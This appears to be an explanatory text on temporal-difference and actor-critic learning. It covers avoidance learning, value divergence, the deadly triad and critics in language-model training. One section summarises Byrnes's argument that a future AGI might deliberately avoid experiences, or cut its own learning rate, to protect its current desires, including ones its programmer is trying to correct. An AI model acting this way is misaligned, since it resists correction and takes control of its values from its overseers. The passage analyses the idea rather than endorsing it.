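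Early experience also affects which rule people learn. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention*, arranged the first 24 trials so that some people met a dangerous bee before they had seen every kind of safe one. When people got feedback only on the bees they approached, 42.7 per cent of this group were using a one-feature rule at the end, compared with 21.3 per cent of those who saw the bees in random order. With full feedback, the share was at most 8 per cent whatever the order. In this experiment, people who mostly used a one-feature rule also scored lower, finishing with about 98 points compared with 123 for those who mostly used the full rule.

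### Avoidance that outlasts the danger

A negative prediction can keep an agent away from a place long after the danger has gone. In a typical experiment, a light comes on and a shock follows unless the animal jumps over a barrier. Suppose the shock counts as −10, safety as 0, and the critic and actor both have a learning rate of 0.5. The trial ends with either the shock or the jump. A rat that stays on the first trial and jumps on every later one would learn as follows:

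| Trial | Rat's action | δ | Value of the light afterwards | Preference for jumping afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stays, shock | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | jumps | 5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | jumps | 2.5 | −1.25 | 3.75 |
| 4 | jumps | 1.25 | −0.63 | 4.38 |
| 11 | jumps | 0.01 | −0.005 | 4.995 |

On the second trial the rat receives no primary reward, but it leaves a state with a value of −5 for one with a value of 0. The error is 0 + 0 − (−5) = 5, and this relief strengthens jumping.

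O. H. Mowrer described much the same process in 1947, without the calculations. In his two-factor theory, the animal first learns to fear the cue, as Pavlov's dogs learned to expect food. Escaping the cue then reduces the fear, which reinforces the response. Moutoussis, Bentall and colleagues (2008) put the idea into TD terms in *A temporal difference account of avoidance learning*, treating arrival at safety as an outcome better than the animal had predicted.

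The two accounts differ over what should happen once the experimenter turns off the shock. According to two-factor theory, each jump gives the rat another light without a shock, so its fear and relief should both fade, and eventually it should stop jumping. In an actor-critic model, the fear also fades, but the preference for jumping is a separate number. Once the value of the light reaches zero, another jump produces an error of zero, so the preference doesn't change. The first shock also lowered the preference for staying to −5. If the rat chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its preference, it will now stay about once in 22,000 trials.

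Experiments favour the actor-critic prediction on this point. In the early 1950s, Richard Solomon and colleagues trained dogs to jump to avoid shocks, and the dogs kept jumping long after the last shock. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, adds that the strength of avoidance does not correlate with visible fear, which also fits a model with separate numbers for avoidance and fear. Defenders of two-factor theory reply that fear is an inner expectation and need not show in behaviour. Animals can also learn to avoid shocks that come without a warning signal, but the passage of time could serve as a cue.

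Avoidance does not always persist, however. Myers, Smith and colleagues built a reinforcement learning model of rats pressing a lever to avoid punishment, and it reproduced both the acquisition and the decline of avoidance. Simulations in *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* suggest that a safety signal can act as a conditioned reinforcer of avoidance, which may help to maintain the behaviour. Removing the signal speeds up extinction in female rats but not in males, and the model reproduces this difference.

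In the rat example, the critic's final prediction is correct, because a rat that always jumps will get no shock and the light is therefore worth 0. The outdated part is the actor's preference for jumping. If an experimenter turned off the shock and then blocked the barrier, the rat would stay and nothing would happen. The error would be 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, so the preference would not change. A Q-learning agent, by contrast, stores a separate value for staying. After one shock that value would be −5, and a single harmless stay would raise it to −2.5.

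If jumping carries no penalty, the persistent avoidance is pointless but harmless. It becomes self-defeating if, for example, food worth 2 points now lies on the side with the light. The rat then misses 2 points on every trial by avoiding a shock that no longer exists. Blocking the barrier would then help even the actor-critic rat, because finding the food would produce an error of 2 and strengthen staying.

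### High values that fall too slowly

An agent does test a value that is too high, but the correction can still be expensive. Suppose it chooses between a reward of 1 now and a cue with a stored value of 5, but this time the cue is really worth only 0.5. With γ at 0.9, the agent takes the cue as long as its stored value is above 1/0.9, or about 1.11. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after n visits the stored value is

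V = 0.5 + 4.5 × 0.9ⁿ

This is about 1.18 after 18 visits and 1.11 after 19, just low enough for the agent to switch to the reward. Each of the 19 visits brought the equivalent of 0.45 points instead of 1, so the agent has lost about 10.5 points.

A learning rate of 0.5 would cut the number of visits to three. But many cues give rewards irregularly, and a high learning rate makes the agent overreact to single outcomes. If the cue gave 5 points one time in ten, a single reward could raise its value from 0.5 to 2.75 and lead the agent to return. A few unlucky visits to a cue that was good on average could lower its value so much that the agent stopped going, as in the hot stove effect.

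Correction is much slower when the agent can stay in the same unrewarded state. The next state is then also the current one, so the error is 0 + γV − V = −(1 − γ)V. After each step the value becomes

V × [1 − α(1 − γ)]

With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the factor in brackets is 0.999, and the value takes about 693 steps to halve. If the state starts with a value of 10 and the agent can leave at any time, ending the run with a reward of 1, a greedy agent will wait about 2,300 steps before it leaves. At the start, the discounted value of a reward that far away is practically zero. Even with a learning rate of 1, the value would take 69 steps to halve, because each update reduces it by only 1 per cent.

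With γ at 1, the value would never fall, as in the ring of rooms. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes a related arrangement in his model of the brain. A learned predictor predicts, for instance, that food is on its way, and innate circuits either replace the prediction with their own signal or leave it unchanged. If they leave the prediction unchanged, it also becomes the target from which the predictor learns. The error is then zero however wrong the prediction is, and the predictor is not corrected until the innate circuits replace its prediction. This is a hypothesis about the brain, but the same arithmetic applies to any predictor that trains on its own output.

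### Deliberate incomplete exploration

The agents described so far miss information by accident, but an agent that can foresee how an experience would change it may also avoid the experience on purpose. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls this deliberate incomplete exploration and gives the example of his own refusal to smoke. He avoids cigarettes because he expects that smoking would make him want to smoke more, which he doesn't want now, and not because he expects smoking to be unpleasant.

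Byrnes considers an agent that does not yet exist, one that would plan using a model of the world, understand its own learning process and keep adjusting its desires by TD learning. Reading that cigarettes are addictive, for example, would improve its predictions about smokers, but only the reward from smoking could make it want a cigarette. The agent would score a plan using its current values, before the reward from carrying out the plan had changed them.

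Byrnes illustrates the motive with a man who has spent years campaigning for nuclear disarmament and is offered a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He would refuse it because he wants the campaign to succeed, and if he were content, he would abandon it. An agent with almost any goal for the distant future has a reason to keep that goal, since it is more likely to achieve something it continues to want. Byrnes considers keeping the goal a very strong default but not a certainty, because people often welcome changes in their desires and see them as growing wiser.

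Deliberate avoidance differs from the hot stove effect because the agent may predict the reward correctly and still refuse it. If the avoided experience would bring more primary reward in the long run, the refusal is self-defeating. Byrnes points out that deliberate avoidance can protect both desires that the programmer likes and desires that the programmer is trying to correct. An agent with access to its own code might protect its desires more directly by reducing its learning rate.

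Avoidance of this kind works only if the agent can recognise the dangerous experiences and do without them. A person can live a normal life without ever smoking, for example. But if the reward in almost every task differs slightly from what the agent wants, there is no particular experience to avoid, and ordinary work would gradually shift the agent's values.

### Remedies and their costs

Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best. Liquin and Gopnik (2022) point out that exploring takes time and energy and sometimes leads to bad outcomes, which is why most algorithms explore mainly at the beginning. They also found that children explored more than adults, and learned more, in a task with a learning trap.

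Starting with optimistic values is one way to encourage early exploration. If the agent in the opening example had started with a value of 5 for the cue instead of 0.5, it would have taken the cue at once and kept taking it. However, the agent would also be slow to correct its value for every poor cue. It would lose about 10.5 points over 19 visits to each cue worth 0.5, or more than a thousand points across a hundred such cues. Once the agent has lowered a poor cue's value, the initial optimism no longer leads it to try the cue again, so it won't discover any later improvement.

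An exploration bonus can lead the agent to retry a neglected action. One version adds 0.05 × √τ to the predicted value of each action, where τ is the number of choices since the agent last took that action. In the opening example, the neglected cue has a predicted value of 0.45 and the immediate reward is 1, so the agent tries the cue again after about 120 choices. With a learning rate of 0.1, this visit raises the cue's stored value from 0.5 to 0.95. The bonus leads to a second visit nine choices later, which raises the stored value to about 1.36. After that, the agent chooses the cue even without the bonus.

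The same bonus is much less effective against a strong false fear. If the cue's stored value were −10, the agent would stay away for about 40,000 choices. A larger bonus would shorten the wait but also make the agent return more often to things that really are harmful.

Forced exposure makes the agent try options regardless of their stored values. A program can replace one choice in twenty with a random pick between the two options, so that the agent takes the neglected one about once in 40 choices. In the opening example, this would correct the agent's behaviour after about 80 choices on average. With a stored value of −10, it would need 13 visits, or about 520 choices instead of 40,000. But random choice does not avoid danger. A rat that stayed beside the light once in 40 trials would keep getting shocks for as long as the experimenter left them on. Single random choices also rarely reveal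 a reward that requires several unfamiliar steps in a row. With a one-in-40 chance of taking each step, the agent will complete five in a row about once in 100 million attempts.

A teacher can plan what a learner sees more carefully, but this doesn't always work. Liu and colleagues showed one group every kind of safe bee before the first dangerous one. When people got feedback only on the bees they approached, 28.9 per cent of this group still ended up with a one-feature rule, no better than the 21.3 per cent in the group that saw the bees in random order. Telling people about the bees they had avoided worked much better. It also lets them learn without being stung, but outside an experiment, often nobody knows what would have happened.

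## Predictions learned from other predictions

In the examples so far, each state had its own entry in a table, so lowering the value of one corridor left every other value unchanged. Most real tasks have too many states for a table. A program that receives camera images of the warehouse will almost never get the same image twice, so it has to apply what it learned from one image to similar ones. It usually does this with a neural network, a formula that computes a value from a description of the state using many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. All states share the same weights, so correcting the value of one state also changes the values of others.

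Sharing weights lets a program learn from limited experience, but it causes a problem for TD learning. The target r + γV(next) comes from the same network as V(current), so an update that raises V(current) towards the target may also raise V(next), which moves the target further away.

### Two states and one weight

A small example from John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy shows how badly learning predictions from other predictions can fail. The program has one weight, w, and computes the value of the first state as w and the value of the second as 2w. The first state leads to the second and every reward is zero, so both true values are 0 and the correct weight is 0.

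Suppose the program learns only from the move between the first state and the second. The TD error is

δ = 0 + γ × 2w − w = (2γ − 1)w

and the update changes w to

w + αδ = w × [1 + α(2γ − 1)]

If γ is above one half, the factor in brackets is greater than 1, and w moves further from zero with every update. In his lecture slides, Josiah Hanna of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sets w to 10, γ to 0.99 and α to 0.1. The two values are then 10 and 20, the target for the first state is 19.8, and the error is 9.8. The update raises the first value to 10.98, but it also raises the second to 21.96. The new target is 21.74, so the error has grown to 10.76.

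Each update multiplies w by 1.098. After 100 updates, w has grown about 11,500-fold, from 10 to roughly 115,000, although the agent has never received any reward. With a table, the first value would have climbed from 10 to 19.8, which is still wrong, and stopped there.

### The deadly triad

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the three conditions that together make this growth possible the "deadly triad". They are shared parameters (known as function approximation), bootstrapping, and off-policy learning. Off-policy learning means learning the values of one policy from data that another policy produced, or from data that contain states in different proportions than the first policy would visit them. The two-state program is off-policy because it never learns from the second state, although any agent that leaves the first state must pass through the second.

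Removing any one of these conditions stops the growth in this example. Storing each state's value separately in a table removes the shared weight. The program can remove bootstrapping by waiting until the run ends and using the total reward it received as the target. That total is 0, so each update multiplies w by 0.9, and 100 updates reduce it from 10 to less than 0.0003.

Suppose the second state leads back to itself nine times in ten and otherwise ends the run. The average error there is 0.9 × 0.99 × 2w − 2w = −0.218w. Because the second value is 2w, the update to w is twice α times this error, which lowers w by about 4.4 per cent. An update in the first state raises w by 9.8 per cent. An agent that follows the policy makes, on average, ten moves in the second state for each move in the first, so w shrinks towards zero. If the program instead updates both states equally often, which makes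 the learning off-policy, w still grows. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) make the same point about equal updating when the discount factor is high in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the triad to explain why two early systems behaved differently. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, combined bootstrapping with a neural network and played well. It learned from games played by the same policy whose values it was estimating. In 1995, Leemon Baird constructed a six-state task in which Q-learning's weights grew without limit. His program updated all the states equally often, regardless of how often the policy would have visited them. Its value function was a weighted sum, so the instability does not require a neural network.

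An ordinary learning program reduces a fixed measure of error, which keeps its estimates from diverging in this way. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that TD learning in general has no such measure because its targets change with its own estimates.

Baird's remedy, a form of Bellman residual minimisation, reduces a fixed measure, the squared TD error. In the two-state example, each update multiplies w by 1 − α(2γ − 1)², or about 0.904. The method converges, but often to different values from TD learning, and it was the less accurate of the two in the humanoid test by Fujimoto and colleagues.

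Two later methods stay closer to the original goal. Gradient TD changes the direction of each update to keep learning stable, and emphatic TD gives some states more weight to correct for the unrepresentative data. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) describes them as the most important solutions for estimating a given policy's values. In 2018, however, van Hasselt and colleagues noted that researchers had mostly not extended the available solutions to neural networks and that few people used them in practice.

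Many programs use a simpler device called a target network, a copy of the value network that supplies V(next) and stays fixed between periodic refreshes. In the two-state example, w moves towards a fixed target of 1.98 times the copied weight. If the program refreshes the copy every 100 updates, w roughly doubles in that time instead of growing 11,500-fold. The weight still grows without limit, so the target network only delays the failure.

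### How often deep Q-learning fails

The deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play many Atari video games in the 2010s despite combining all three parts of the triad. It used a neural network, bootstrapped after every step and learned from stored experience that its earlier policies had produced. To find out why it worked, van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants on 57 games, three times each. They limited every reward to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so true values had to lie between −100 and 100, and any prediction outside that range had to be false.

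With the basic form of Q-learning, 61 per cent of the runs produced such impossible values at some point. The rate depended on the settings:

| Change to basic Q-learning | Runs with impossible values before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after ten steps instead of one | 94% | 21% |
| Larger networks instead of small ones | 53% | 67% |
| Replaying surprising experiences much more often | 52% | 77% |

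The first and last rows fit the theory. Waiting ten steps before bootstrapping puts more actual reward into the target, while replaying surprising experiences more often makes the data less representative of the policy. Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to behave more like tables and be more stable, but the larger networks were less stable, although they played better.

Predictions did not grow without limit in any run, but they often rose above a million before returning to the possible range. The two-state example can behave the same way if the program has a second adjustable number u and computes the two values as w(u + 1) and w(u + 2) instead of w and 2w. Both values grow at first but eventually settle at zero.

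Runs with impossible values tended to score badly. Some programs still played reasonably well with predictions around 1,000, probably because they ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

These experiments are now dated, since each run was short and used a fairly small network. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) suggests that the growth starts with inflated values for actions missing from the stored experience. When the program had to choose actions close to the stored ones, the growth was much smaller but did not disappear, and the program explored less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, attributes DQN's success to target networks and replayed experience, which kept learning stable enough in practice without removing the underlying instability.

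### The highest of several noisy estimates

Q-learning's target uses the highest stored value among the next actions. Even if every stored value is correct on average, the highest one will usually be too high. Suppose a state has ten actions, all with a true value of 0, and each stored value is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The highest is 1 unless all ten are too low, which happens once in 1,024 cases. On average, the highest stored value is therefore about 0.998.

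This can lead an agent to give up primary reward for nothing. With γ at 0.99, an agent choosing between a reward of 0.9 now and a move to this state would almost always move. If every later state had the same problem and the errors never averaged out, each target would also include the inflation of the next state's value, and the total inflation would approach 0.99 × 0.998/(1 − 0.99), or about 99.

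An agent can correct an inflated value by trying the action, as in the example of the overvalued cue. But after it lowers one of the ten values, it switches to another action whose value is still too high. A state with many uncertain actions can therefore remain overvalued long after the agent corrects the first action's value.

Double Q-learning reduces the bias by using one set of estimates to select the action and another to supply its value. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the value of the selected action is 0 on average in this example, because the errors that made it look best in the first set do not affect its value in the second. The usual version for DQN selects the action with the current network and takes its value from the target network. These networks share much of their training history, so their errors are not fully independent.

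To separate the effects of reducing overestimation and slowing the target, van Hasselt and colleagues also tested a version that used the target network only to select the action. It produced impossible values in 33 per cent of runs, compared with 61 per cent for basic Q-learning and about 10 per cent for the usual version of double Q-learning, so both changes helped.

Double estimators can also underestimate values. Suppose two actions are truly worth 1 and 0, and each estimate is again 1 too high or 1 too low. The worse action has the higher estimate in the first set a quarter of the time. The second set's estimate for the selected action therefore averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, although the better action is worth 1.

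### Learning from a fixed dataset

A program may have to learn only from recorded data because experiments are expensive or dangerous. It then cannot correct an inflated value by trying the action. Suppose a program learns only from the warehouse's records of a driver who always picked up the small parcel at the junction. The records contain no turns into the corridor, but the network still computes a value for turning, based on what it learned from the recorded actions. If that value is 6, nothing in the data will lower it.

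Fujimoto and colleagues called this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018). Q-learning makes it worse by taking the maximum predicted value. Because the false 6 is higher than the 1 point for the small parcel, Q-learning also uses the 6 as the target for the move that led to the junction. The error can then spread to every earlier state in the records. More training on the same data will spread it further without revealing it.

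Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, keeps the learned policy close to the actions in the data. It uses a second model to propose actions that resemble the recorded ones and chooses only from those. At the junction, it would leave out the turn because the driver never made it.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested this idea on several Atari games, using data from a single policy for each. The standard algorithms did worse than a DQN that could play the games itself. They also did worse than the policy that had produced the data, so simply imitating that policy would have been better. A version of batch-constrained Q-learning performed best, and the strongest algorithms also had the most stable value estimates.

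Conservative value methods, a related approach, allow unfamiliar actions but lower their predicted values. The program then chooses an action that is rare in the data only if its original predicted value was much higher than the alternatives. In the warehouse, a deduction of more than 5 would keep the cart at the small parcel.

Both methods have the same drawback as the hot stove effect. If there really is a 10-point parcel at the end of the corridor, the cautious program will never find it. That may be acceptable when mistakes are dangerous, but it limits the program to improvements that the data already support.

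### Critics in language-model training

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action, and the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. For a mathematics problem, the only reward may come after the model has written thousands of tokens, when a program checks the final answer against the correct one.

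Developers first trained language models in this way mainly with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The critic predicts the final reward from each point in the answer. In many systems the primary reward comes from another network, the reward model. As *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains, the reward model stays fixed during training, while the critic keeps learning because the policy changes.

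PPO trains each token on its advantage, an estimate of how much better the answer went after that token than the critic had predicted. With γ at 1, which is usual for language models, the calculation is

A(t) = δ(t) + λδ(t+1) + λ²δ(t+2) + …

where δ(t) is the TD error at token t and λ (lambda) is a number from 0 to 1. If λ is 0, only the TD error at that token counts. If λ is 1, all the later predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus the critic's prediction at token t. Values in between reduce the noise in the signal but make it depend more on the critic.

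A common setting for λ is 0.95. The final reward appears only in the last TD error, so its weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, for a token 100 places before the end, and about 5 × 10⁻²³ for a token 1,000 places before the end. Almost all of the training signal for an early token then comes from changes in the critic's predictions over the next few dozen tokens. If the critic is trained with the same λ, the final reward also contributes almost nothing to training its early predictions.

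### PPO's failure on long answers

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) showed that a wrong critic can make a model perform worse as it trains. They trained a 32-billion-parameter language model to solve mathematics problems by writing long chains of reasoning. A rule-based checker gave 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its test results got worse.

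They traced this to the common shortcut of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model, which is trained to score finished answers. Such a model tends to give unfinished answers lower scores, so its output rises as the answer goes on, even when the chance of success has not changed. PPO treats each rise as a sign that the latest token was good.

For example, suppose the critic's prediction rises by 0.001 with every token. With λ at 0.95, the rises add about 0.02 to the advantage of a token far from the end, but only about 0.004 to that of a token with four rises left. The bias therefore favours early tokens over late ones, and Yuan and colleagues identify this as the cause of the shorter answers. The checker did not reward answers for being short. Training made the answers worse by the checker's measure because the critic's false predictions outweighed the reward that should have corrected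 them.

Yuan and colleagues made two changes. Before training the actor, they trained the critic on complete answers from a fixed policy, using the final reward as the target at every token. During the main training, they kept λ at 1 for the critic but used a lower value for the actor. The critic therefore learned directly from reward, while the actor still got a less noisy signal.

Ordinary PPO solved 5.6 per cent of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) in a single attempt, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. The revised method solved 41.3 per cent with the actor's λ at 0.95, 41.9 per cent at 0.99 and 29.4 per cent at 1. In this experiment, the actor benefited from relying partly on predictions, although full returns were best for the critic.

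Another problem with a fixed λ is that the weight of the final reward depends on the length of the answer. *VAPO* (2025) therefore raises λ for longer answers, using λ = 1 − 1/(cH), where H is the length in tokens and c is a setting. With c at 0.5, the final reward has a weight of about 0.14 at the first token, whether the answer is 1,000 or 10,000 tokens long. The full method, which includes other changes, scored 60, compared with 5 for plain PPO and 50 for DAPO, a leading method without a critic.

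The critic also has to learn quickly enough to be useful. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents that use a computer's command line, uses a λ of 1 and trains the critic before changing the policy. In trial runs with a large model, the critic's learning rate was at first ten times the actor's, and the critic's explained variance was −39, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Doubling the critic's learning rate raised its explained variance to 0.11, which is still weak.

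### A critic that misses changes within an answer

Training on full returns removes the critic's dependence on later predictions, but the critic still uses the same parameters to predict the value of every state. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a different error in critics trained with λ at 1. To estimate a model's chance of success directly, they stopped it partway through its answers and had it finish each one many times from that point. The chance of success often changed sharply after a particular step, but the critic's prediction hardly changed.

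One reason they give is that the final reward is the target at every token. Suppose an answer passes through two states with true values of 0.2 and 0.8 and turns out to be correct, for a reward of 1. The correct predictions have an average squared error of (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34. Predicting 0.5 for both states gives 0.25, so the training rule favours the flat prediction on this single answer.

This cannot be the whole explanation. If the predictions were stored in a table and trained on enough answers, they would still settle at 0.2 and 0.8, because only a fifth of the answers that pass through the first state would succeed. The flattening must also depend on limited data or on how the network generalises. Li and colleagues found evidence that generalisation plays a part. Neighbouring states differ by only one token, so the critic represents them similarly and training pushes their predictions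 in similar directions.

Their remedy is to train the critic on only a few widely spaced points in each answer, though it still makes predictions at every token. With three points per answer, the critic's error fell by 36 per cent early in the answer, 11 per cent in the middle and 21 per cent near the end. The trained models also solved more problems. Training on fewer points helped because training on every token had mostly repeated the same correction.

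### Training without a critic

Another response to an unreliable critic is to remove it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25. Every token gets an advantage of 0.75 if its answer is correct and −0.25 if it is wrong. The original version also divides these numbers by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

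GRPO became popular after the company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes replacing the critic with a comparison of several answers as the standard way to train reasoning models.

GRPO doesn't use a learned value, so none can outweigh the reward. But it assigns credit crudely. If the model makes a mistake and fixes it before reaching a correct answer, the tokens of the mistake get the same credit as those of the correction. GRPO also needs a group of answers to each question, which takes a lot of compute when an answer involves hours of work. If all the answers in a group are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them.

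These drawbacks have renewed interest in critics. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The researchers varied the batch size, the number of answers or attempts used for each update. A larger batch averages out noise but does not remove a bias that every answer shares. They therefore expected a critic to help most with small batches, and a misleading critic to become a disadvantage as batches grew.

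The results largely fit this expectation. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and 16. With batches of 1,024 or more, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. The versions that relied most on the critic's predictions lost their lead first. GRPO beat those versions at large batch sizes in six of seven settings.

For longer tasks on a computer's command line, PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the two were level at 2,048. One version of PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 in about a quarter of the computing time. The evidence from these tasks is weaker because Wei and colleagues trained each combination only once.

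Their results differ from those of Yuan and colleagues on one point. In simulated control tasks, removing bootstrapping from the actor's signal made almost no difference compared with using a little of it. But Yuan and colleagues saw a large drop on mathematics problems. The tasks and models were too different to show which result is more typical.

Other researchers have looked for predictions that are better or take less compute. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimates the expected reward from the language model's internal activity, which avoids training a second large network. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that methods with a critic need fewer samples to learn than methods without one. Developers can also reward individual reasoning steps, which leaves fewer steps between an action and its reward.

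### Learned value without a chain of predictions

Dropping the critic removes conditioned reinforcement along with its errors. O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues, in *PVLV*, proposed a model of animal learning in 2007 that keeps conditioned reinforcement but trains it only on primary reward. PVLV stands for "primary value, learned value". Its primary value system learns to predict food at the moment it is due, much as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Its learned value system gives cues their value. When primary reward is present or expected, the value L of a cue changes by

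ΔL = ε(r − L)

where r is the primary reward and ε is a learning rate. At all other times, L stays the same.

The restriction on timing solves a problem with the older rule. When a light comes on ten seconds before food, the reward at that moment is zero, so a learner that compared the light's value with the reward at every moment would learn to give the light no value. In PVLV, the light's value changes only when food arrives or is expected. Between rewards, the light can still produce a learning signal that strengthens actions.

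The formula contains no prediction about a later state, so one false value cannot serve as the target for another. If the cart's program worked this way, with ε at 0.2, the first empty trip would lower the lamp's value from 10 to 8. The correction would not have to pass back through the corridor first. O'Reilly and colleagues explain that if the learned value system trained on its own signals, the resulting feedback loop would drive the values to their maximum and make extinction practically impossible.

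To connect the lamp directly to reward, the cart would have to remember the lamp until it reached the end of the corridor. O'Reilly and colleagues see support for this in animals, which need the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex to learn about a cue that disappears before the reward, but not about one that stays on. The model also works well with irregular delays. For example, a dog can learn that the jingle of a leash means a walk, even if its owner sometimes stops to check email first.

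PVLV handles long chains of cues less well than TD learning. TD learning can pass value from one cue to the next indefinitely, while PVLV needs additional brain systems even for second-order conditioning. O'Reilly and colleagues cite experiments in which damage to different parts of the amygdala affected first-order and second-order conditioning separately. They found only two sources on third-order conditioning, which described it as weak or absent. This fits their model, but so few published experiments provide little evidence that animals are incapable of third-order conditioning.

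Steven Byrnes drew on the model in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* to suggest that no part of the brain uses TD learning. He has since added a note saying that the post contains important errors, though he still thinks much of the general picture is right.

A false value can survive even in PVLV. The cue's value changes only while the animal receives or expects primary reward, so it stops falling if the expectation disappears first. Suppose the cue's value and the expectation both start at 1, and the food stops coming. On each trial the expectation halves, and the cue loses a fifth of its remaining value as long as the expectation is at least 0.1. The cue's value then falls on only four trials and stays at about 0.41, however many more times the cue appears without food. O'Reilly and colleagues avoid this by making the cue's value change slightly faster than the expectation.

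## Cues chosen over food: animal experiments and the models of them

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for zoos, shop displays and television commercials. By 1961 they had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, using methods from laboratories like Skinner's. An animal that gets food for an action should keep doing it, and theirs usually did. But *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) also describes animals that learned a task well and then lost food because they would not stop handling the object that earned it.

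### Animals that kept their tokens

One raccoon had to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box. It easily learned to pick up a coin but was reluctant to let go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it and getting its food. When the Brelands required two coins per reward, the raccoon spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it brought no food, so the Brelands gave up on the display.

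Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. At first they did this quickly and neatly, but over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with its snout and toss them in the air. In the end a pig could take about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, which was too slow to earn enough food for the day. Making the pigs hungrier did not help. Similarly, about a fifth of the chickens that were supposed to peck plastic capsules off a slide started dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor.

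The coins had come before food many times, so a cached value explains why the animals found them attractive, but not why the animals kept them. Suppose food is worth 1, holding a coin has a stored value of 0.9, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Dropping the coin into the box and eating gives a TD error of 1 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.1, while holding it for another move gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. A TD learner should therefore learn to drop the coin sooner.

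The Brelands pointed out that the useless actions were the ones each species uses on food. Pigs root, chickens hammer seed pods and insects, and raccoons rub crayfish, which may help to remove the shell. The Brelands called the problem instinctive drift because the learned behaviour gave way to innate behaviour. Their report consists of trainers' observations, with few counts and no comparison groups, so it can't show whether the animals treated the coins as food because the coins predicted food or because they were good to handle. Experiments with pigeons tested this under more controlled conditions.

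### Pecking that cancels the food

In 1968 Brown and Jenkins lit a small disc, called a key, shortly before giving a pigeon grain. The grain came whatever the pigeon did. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, a review, reports that 68 of their 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, most for the first time between trials 20 and 40. The pecking might have been ordinary reward learning, since a pigeon that happened to peck would get grain soon afterwards.

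Williams and Williams ruled that out in 1969 by making a peck turn off the light and cancel the grain. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reports that most of the pigeons pecked less than they would have without the penalty but did not stop, and that only one collected more than 90 per cent of the available food.

An actor-critic program would have stopped pecking. If food comes on half of the trials, the lit key has a value of 0.5. The error is the reward plus the next state's value minus the key's value, so it is 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 after a peck and 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 after holding back. Both errors make pecking less likely. A planner would also stop once it had learned that pecking cancels the food.

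Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, tested whether pigeons peck because they fail to notice that pecking cancels the food. They gave the same birds two kinds of trial, matched for how often food came. Pecking a red key cancelled the food, while pecking a white key had no effect on it. The pigeons were sensitive to the difference, but they still pecked the red key.

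Williams and Williams found something similar when they lit a second key at the same time as the first. Pecks at the second key did not prevent food, and the pigeons moved most of their pecking to it. When the experimenters swapped the roles of the two keys without warning, the birds soon switched keys. The consequences of pecking influenced where the birds pecked but did not stop them from pecking.

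The pecks also seem to be of two kinds. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, found that whether a peck was rewarded affected the number of long pecks but not short ones. They proposed that short pecks come from the pigeon's normal way of feeding. If so, a pigeon that has learned that the key predicts food does not also have to learn to peck the key.

The size of the effect is in dispute. Sanabria and colleagues ran a similar procedure and saw much less pecking, roughly the amount that remains after ordinary extinction. Their key stayed lit for a fixed time even after a peck, which may have affected the result.

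### An automatic response in competition with a learned one

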